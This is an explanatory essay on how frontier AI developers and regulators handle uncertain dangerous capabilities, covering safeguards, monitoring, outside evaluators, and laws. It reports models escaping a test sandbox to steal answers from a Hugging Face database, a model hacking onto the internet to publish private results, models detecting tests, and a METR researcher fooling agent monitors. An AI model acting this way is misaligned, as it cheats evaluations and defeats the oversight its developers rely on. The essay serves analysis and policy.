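Results on other tests were mixed. Anthropic had set 80% as the level of concern for two long virology tasks, and Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on only 17, one fewer than an earlier Claude model. The level of concern was 27. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, whose ratio in the planning trial was 1.70, didn't meet the threshold.

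Anthropic explains that its framework required the higher standard if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Uncertainty therefore counted in favour of safeguards. An inability argument has to show that the model is safe without them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes new safeguards for Opus 4. Other AI models, called classifiers, read users' requests and Opus 4's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. The company exempted some vetted organisations from certain blocks. It also offered rewards to people who found *universal jailbreaks*, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. To make the model's weights harder to steal, it tightened security around them, for example by limiting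 how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are a very large file, so this limit would slow down a thief trying to copy them.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code. The company treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

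ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the other models but below the typical expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten questions that needed extensive searches of scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the model thought it could help people considerably, especially those with laboratory experience. They also found that it made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

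SecureBio's tests also show how unreliable such evidence can be. During two of them, the model seemed to change and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long searches. It then scored below o3. Those scores are very weak evidence of what the model could do when it was working normally.

OpenAI's main reason was that its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model seemed only slightly better than the last, but the improvements could add up. If every new model raised a novice's chance of success by a tenth, no single comparison would look alarming, yet the chance would more than double after eight models. This is a serious weakness of judging a model safe because it is about as capable as the last one.

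According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had the model refuse requests that might be meant to help make a biological weapon and sent suspicious ones to experts for review. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way the following month, again without definitive evidence.

Later research hasn't shown whether the two companies were right, because too few people finished that summer's laboratory trial to settle the question.

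### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

The decision about GPT-6 Astra also began with uncertainty, but OpenAI soon had much stronger evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model reaches this level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

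METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the rules that OpenAI's framework set for each level. A model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI therefore immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools.

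On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, on which Mythos Preview had reached the top level for about half of the flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers, so it built a version with 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

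These results are much stronger evidence than the biology tests of 2025. A working exploit shows that the model can produce one, whereas a good written plan for a weapon doesn't show that a novice could build it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. But in June 2026, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Mythos 5 had passed a biology threshold much like the one it had been unsure about with Opus 4.

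OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities. It planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised.

### From ability to safeguards

Once a developer accepts that a model may be dangerous, it has to argue that its safeguards will work. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer in 2025 that the industry was "not at all" ready for this, because tests of safeguards were still rudimentary.

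The new argument has a weakness similar to the old one, since testers can find ways past a safeguard but can't show that there are none left. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for harmful cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone making ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once. This figure doesn't estimate the risk of a successful attack, because real attempts aren't independent and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and account monitoring. But it shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone.

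Developers can at least correct a failed safeguard. When someone reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks. A developer that has published the weights can't do this for copies that other people already have.

The change also makes it less important to determine exactly what a model can do. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 says that if the company already has the necessary protections in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but it may leave the inventory of the model's capabilities less complete in the fields where the model is most dangerous.

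### Safety margins and retesting

A *safety margin* is the gap between the test result at which a developer acts and the level it considers dangerous. It must be large enough to cover whatever the tests missed and how much models will improve before the next test.

Suppose a developer needs its safeguards ready before a model can do cyber tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. It tests every six months, and time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI had estimated. The horizon could grow to 2.4 times its length between tests, so the developer should act when a model's measured horizon reaches about 3.3 hours. If skilled users might also get twice the measured horizon out of the model, the developer should act at about 1.7 hours.

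In practice, few thresholds are precise enough for a developer to tell how far below them a model is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recommend safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them.

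METR found in December 2025 that nine of twelve frameworks addressed when or how often the company would test its models. Companies typically test during training, before release and after release. Anthropic's current framework also requires the company to publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

Margins and retesting give little protection against an ability that nobody has thought of. A margin applies only to what a test measures, and repeating a biology test won't reveal that a model is good at pension fraud. Retesting helps only if the developer keeps adding new kinds of task.

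### Limiting who can use the model

Restricting a model's release keeps all of its abilities from people without access, including any abilities the developer doesn't know about. Anthropic did this when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. But the public also couldn't use the model for harmless purposes. Restricted release doesn't limit what the selected users do with the model, and it fails if someone steals the weights.

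In June 2026, Anthropic used a narrower restriction to offer one model to two groups. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic provided Mythos 5 without the relevant safeguards to vetted partners that defend important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development, and for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the app tells the user. When the flagged request comes from software that connects to the model directly, the software gets a refusal unless its developer has arranged for another model to take over.

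Anthropic added some of these restrictions even though it judged that the model was below the relevant threshold, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. It called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence of danger from any single test came from an exercise in protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a strategy. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Independent experts estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The sample was small, but the general biologists' success suggests that the model could make up for missing expertise. Anthropic decided that the model was still too weak at open-ended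 ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts.

Fable 5's classifiers respond to the subject of a request, so they may also block an ability nobody has thought of if it falls within a covered subject. If the model could make a toxin by an unknown route, the classifiers would probably still identify a request for it as chemistry. But an unexpected skill at finding tax loopholes would be available to every user, because the classifiers don't cover tax.

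*Staged access* means letting in a few users first and more later, so the developer has time to learn from the early ones. It can reveal unexpected abilities if those users try many kinds of work, but a group of only security specialists will mostly ask about security. OpenAI's extra restrictions on Astra also applied mainly to its cyber abilities, so an unknown ability in another field could have reached ordinary users without going through the small group of testers.

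### Monitoring real use

Monitoring offers the best chance of finding an ability that nobody thought to test, because users bring tasks that testers never imagined. But a person or program has to recognise the ability as important when it appears. A monitor built to detect weapons work will miss a brilliant tax scheme. OpenAI's monitor for Astra is more general because it is designed to detect actions that the model had no permission to take, whatever the field. It could catch an unforeseen method of breaking into a system, but it wouldn't flag something harmful that a user had the model do within its permissions.

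Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's internal system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it watches. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity, but an agent could do a lot of damage in that hour.

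Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less useful. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says he expects models' reasoning to get harder to monitor. A log of the model's actions would still be informative, but only after the model has acted.

### Models in use before release

Release decisions come late if the developer is already using the model. Staff may work with it for weeks before release. Testers often use helpful-only versions, which don't refuse requests, so testing a dangerous skill can itself cause harm.

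Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how two OpenAI models cheated on a cyber test in July 2026. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were running without their usual safeguards. They got out of their isolated environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers. Restricting public access would not have prevented this, because no member of the public was involved. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical, so its framework didn't require the full set of safeguards during development.

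In a separate incident, OpenAI told another unreleased model to keep its test results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and published them. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved the safeguards and then let staff use it again. According to Transformer, the company disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

OpenAI has since moved some decisions to an earlier stage. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that a model like Astra must now pass an alignment evaluation, which tests how it tends to behave, before staff can use it. Business Today, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model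 internal doesn't automatically make it safe.

But an earlier decision has to rely on less evidence. With Mythos Preview, the most concerning behaviour appeared only after internal use had begun. Internal use helps a developer find out what a model can do, because staff give it real work and can report anything surprising. A developer that waited for a complete assessment before letting anyone use the model would lose one of its best ways of making that assessment. It can instead start with a small group of users, strong isolation and full monitoring, and relax these limits as it learns more.

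### What precaution costs and what it misses

One objection to taking precautions without proof is that it withholds useful abilities from people who would do no harm, and both companies acknowledge this problem. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic prioritized catching as many dangerous requests as possible so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and said it would make the classifiers more precise later.

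Even an accurate classifier blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones when the harmful ones are rare. Suppose 10 requests in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It will block about 5,000 legitimate requests, or more than 500 for each dangerous one it stops. The wrongly blocked requests come mostly from people whose work resembles misuse, such as virologists and security engineers. The biologists who used Mythos 5 to protect a crop were doing valuable work, and their result showed how useful the model could be as well as why it was worrying.

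Developers can reduce this drawback by exempting vetted users and by passing blocked requests to an older model instead of refusing them. They can also lift safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Anthropic kept that option open for Opus 4 in May 2025, but by June 2026 it had used its ASL-3 classifiers for chemical and biological misuse on all its recent frontier models. A developer would normally have to show that a model lacks the dangerous ability before removing such a safeguard, but it added the safeguard because it couldn't show that. A provisional precaution may therefore last for years. That may well be worthwhile when the possible harm is a pandemic, but the same reasoning doesn't justify blocking every subject in which a model might do some damage.

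The opposite objection is that safeguards against known dangers don't protect against unknown ones. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They assessed companies' written promises, not their practices, and some companies have since revised their frameworks. But the safeguards have followed a similar pattern, with the first ASL-3 classifiers covering only biological weapons. A forum post, *ChatGPT Agent*, criticizes OpenAI for explaining its precautions in biology at the 2025 launch but saying nothing about whether the model might act against its developer's intentions.

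A developer could add classifiers for more subjects, but that would block more legitimate work and still cover only the dangers the developer had thought of. A developer doesn't need to know which ability is dangerous to protect the weights from theft, isolate models during tests or release them to a small group first. Theft protection and isolation have little direct effect on ordinary users, although they can slow the developer's own research. A small first release affects users more because they have to wait, and how long they wait depends on how much the developer expects the first group to find.

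## What can outside evaluators and regulators find out?

Most of what the public knows about a new model comes from its developer's own tests. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place inside the companies. Outside evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and AISI, can check some of the results and look for abilities that the developer missed. But they face the same difficulties with coverage and elicitation, usually with less time, money and access to the model.

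### Time, access and money

According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap kept them from running large evaluations in the time they had.

Suppose four organisations share a connection that handles 2 million tokens a minute. Each can process 720 million tokens a day, enough for about 14 runs of 50 million tokens, the amount AISI has used in cyber tests. At ten attempts per task, an organisation could cover seven tasks in five days or 30 in three weeks. Tuning a scaffold can take weeks, so a tester with five days would probably have to use one it already had.

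Hard cyber tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million to build, and each flaw would become much less useful as a test once someone published it. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but the model would be practising on software that other people depend on.

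Lawrence Chan, who has since left METR, thinks testers get short deadlines and limited access because they depend on the developers. Companies choose whether to let outsiders test a private model, he told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator that published an embarrassing result might worry about getting less time with the next model. Axios gives no example of this happening and no figures for how common short deadlines are, and its article relies on a few testers who would naturally like more access.

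If anyone can download a model, evaluators can test it without the developer's cooperation. METR says it tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models without company involvement. It takes no payment for risk assessments, although companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free tokens.

The evidence of a staff shortage is mixed. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes outside experts leaving for AI companies in 2026. He notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science. But these experts aren't the engineers who build cyber tests. And METR, in its *Progress Report* (2026), credits strong interest from candidates for its success in hiring researchers that spring.

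### What METR found with more access

Evaluators can find out much more when developers cooperate. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

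METR's evaluation used six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of how they used agents, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Such challenges can reveal abilities that a fixed benchmark would miss, though eight is a small sample. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

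METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. Benchmark scores rarely provide good support for claims that agents can't do something, but METR says its broad analysis and deep access let it make this one without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

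Access helped partly because the claim depends on the company's defences as well as on the model. A tester who could only send prompts to the model would not have learned how well those defences worked. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat, since those models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks.

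The finding covers one kind of harm, and METR expected it to weaken within months as models improved. METR suggests assessing each company periodically instead of each model at release, which makes sense when staff use models long before the public does. With assessments every six months, though, a company could use a new model for almost half a year before anyone outside examined it.

### Evaluators inside the company

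In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to bringing outside evaluators into its offices. OpenAI promised to do something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access".

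CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

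Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators, and only METR has reached the top one. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission but see less than METR. At the lowest level, evaluators such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish them.

Readers can learn less from a favourable review if the company under review could have blocked it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under METR's earlier terms, which let Anthropic block publication. They based their review only on the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company can block reviews, the public may see only the ones it allows, even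 if every published review is honest.

The size of the team also limits what it can find. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests. If he is right, they will do best on questions they have chosen in advance and may have little time to look for abilities nobody has mentioned.

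### Evidence that the public cannot see

A separate METR project shows how access and openness can conflict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate is very uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

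The system card for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's released models, had put the figure at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. An outsider who could test only public models would therefore have tended to underestimate how fast Anthropic was progressing.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, though it also suits Anthropic commercially. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning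 without publishing the evidence.

Readers who can't see all the evidence can still learn from an evaluator's disagreement with a developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that outsiders with access to private data disagreed on this point.

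### The unexpected-capabilities problem

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) explains why incomplete knowledge of a model is a problem for governments as well as developers. Dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably during development and go undetected, and users may bring out more of them after release. A regulator therefore can't simply list the dangerous models and ban them. Waiting for harm before acting is also risky, because safeguards on a released model can fail, and its abilities can spread quickly to other people through theft, copying or published weights.

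One proposal is for developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and keep monitoring for new information about its abilities after release. Regulators would need information about what developers are building and some power to enforce these standards. The measures depend on assessment and monitoring catching enough of the dangerous abilities in time, though they don't require anyone to predict every ability.

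Bengio and colleagues report that it is now more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may lock in ineffective rules and waiting may leave society exposed. When they wrote in early 2026, most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it legally required.

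### What the European Union requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail. Providers must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act contains little detail on how to test. The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, contains much more, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act.

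Signatories must assess four listed risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a process for identifying other systemic risks. Their tests must use state-of-the-art elicitation and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions, for example if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer can't find anyone qualified.

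This comes closer than the American laws to requiring a search for unlisted abilities. But the open-ended testing is meant to help developers understand systemic risks they have already identified. A developer that had never thought of tax loopholes as a systemic risk would have no clear duty to check whether its model can find them.

Under the Code, signatories also run lighter tests at chosen points during development and must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. Reasons could include further training, new tools or a larger computing budget. For their most capable models, they generally have to update the report at least every six months. The rules cover internal use less clearly, because the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. A model that a developer used only for its own research might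 fall outside the Act.

### What American governments require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or require an outside evaluator.

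Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report* says that before SB 53 became law, a state working group recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Senator Scott Wiener said he was considering which of these to include in the bill. The group compared AI with the tobacco and energy industries, where companies had known much more about the dangers than the public did. The final law lets the public see whether a developer used outside evaluators, but does not require developers to use them.

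SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk to cover only a few kinds of event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. A developer can comply without searching for abilities outside this list. The law sets no schedule for retesting an unchanged model, even if someone invents a much better scaffold.

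California goes further than the EU on internal use. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. This matters because some of the most capable models are released late or never. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's assessment covered three recent unreleased models, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026.

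Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to publish safety protocols and report safety incidents. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, whereas SB 53 generally gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline helps regulators respond, but it doesn't make developers look for capabilities that haven't caused an incident.

The federal government intervened in a model's release before it had settled how to test such models. Hashim recounts that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of concerns about its cyber abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview. Hashim welcomed the intervention but noted that officials had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release. Federal agencies had until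 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, according to Axios, and leading developers were meanwhile pushing back on the largely ad hoc testing.

Keeping tests secret stops developers from training on the questions. But it also keeps the public from seeing which abilities the tests cover and how hard the testers tried to bring them out.

In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* notes that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. An evaluator that loses access therefore can't use the accord to regain it in court.

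Regulators may be slow to require a search for unlisted abilities partly because researchers haven't settled how to do one. In the Singapore Consensus statement, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include fast, broad screening for unknown risks among their research priorities and call for secure access for independent testers. A government could fund both before making either compulsory.

### Computing, company size and incidents

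A regulator also has to decide which models or companies the rules apply to, and it can do this without a full list of the models' capabilities. The most common method is to count the arithmetic operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, so the rules can apply before anyone has found a dangerous ability.

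Training compute is a poor guide to ability when methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched two years later with about 10²⁵, and California's definition would not cover the newer model. The count also leaves out what users add with scaffolds and larger token budgets. The definition can also cover mediocre models, since a badly trained model may still use a great deal of computing.

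Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating large developers instead of particular models. Governments already regulate banks and insurers this way, because their risky products change quickly. Rules for the company can cover its internal models, its scaffolds and its security, even if it doesn't yet know which of its models is dangerous. (Ball later joined the White House and then OpenAI, though he and Ramakrishnan wrote the paper before either move.)

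A rule based on company size could miss a small firm that fine-tunes a powerful model it downloaded. Revenue is a particularly awkward measure. California reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a new company could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a model before those duties applied. Regulators can also use company size to decide which developers to examine, but not which capabilities to test for.

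Incident reports can reveal an ability that nobody had listed, because they start from something a model has done. But they arrive only after the event, and only if someone recognises it and reports it. In 2026, OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that an unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet.

The legal definition of an incident can also leave gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a cyber test, so a similar attack might not have to be reported. A regulator that wanted early warning of new abilities would also need reports of near misses.

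### Pachocki's proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another trigger that doesn't depend on listing abilities. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict data. *Perplexity* is another way of expressing a model's loss, or average prediction error:

perplexity = eˡᵒˢˢ

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI published its own losses, which it also calls log-perplexities. The figures below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, with perplexities calculated assuming OpenAI used natural logs.

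| Loss on OpenAI's main test data | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit and not go past it until they can better understand and monitor their models. One possible milestone is a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He would base the limits on perplexity "and other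 measurements", but he gave no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

A developer can measure perplexity while a model is still in training, before anyone has tested a particular ability, and can forecast it more accurately than it can forecast most test scores. Perplexity also captures improvements in training methods, which a count of operations misses. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a much better basis for limits than compute alone.

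Perplexity's largest weakness as a safety metric is that it measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's loss, they could still have made nearly all of that progress. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's post acknowledges the problem and that step-by-step reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

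Developers' scores are also hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which other companies don't have. Even on the same text, the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 760, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800 longer ones. The first model's average loss per token is 0.76 and the second's is 0.95. A rule that stops developers when average loss falls below 0.8 would stop the first developer but not the second.

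Developers could solve the token problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on, and someone independent would have to keep it secret and run the test. Mowshowitz thinks the scores would be useful even before they were comparable between companies, because at first the change from one model to the next within a company matters most.

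A perplexity limit also doesn't show which abilities lie beyond it. OpenAI knows the levels in its table only because it built the models and then saw what they could do. If a dangerous ability appeared at 0.72, a limit of 0.70 would be too late, and a limit of 0.75 might hold back harmless work without anyone knowing why. The record is also short. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had little held-out data to test on, and that the researcher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph could be a measurement artefact.

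A regulator could treat a fall in loss as a reason to require new tests rather than a halt. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The regulator could require developers to run a new, broad search for abilities after each further fall of that size, even if the model had passed all the old tests. Post-training would need a separate rule, because a new reasoning method could greatly improve a model without changing its loss.
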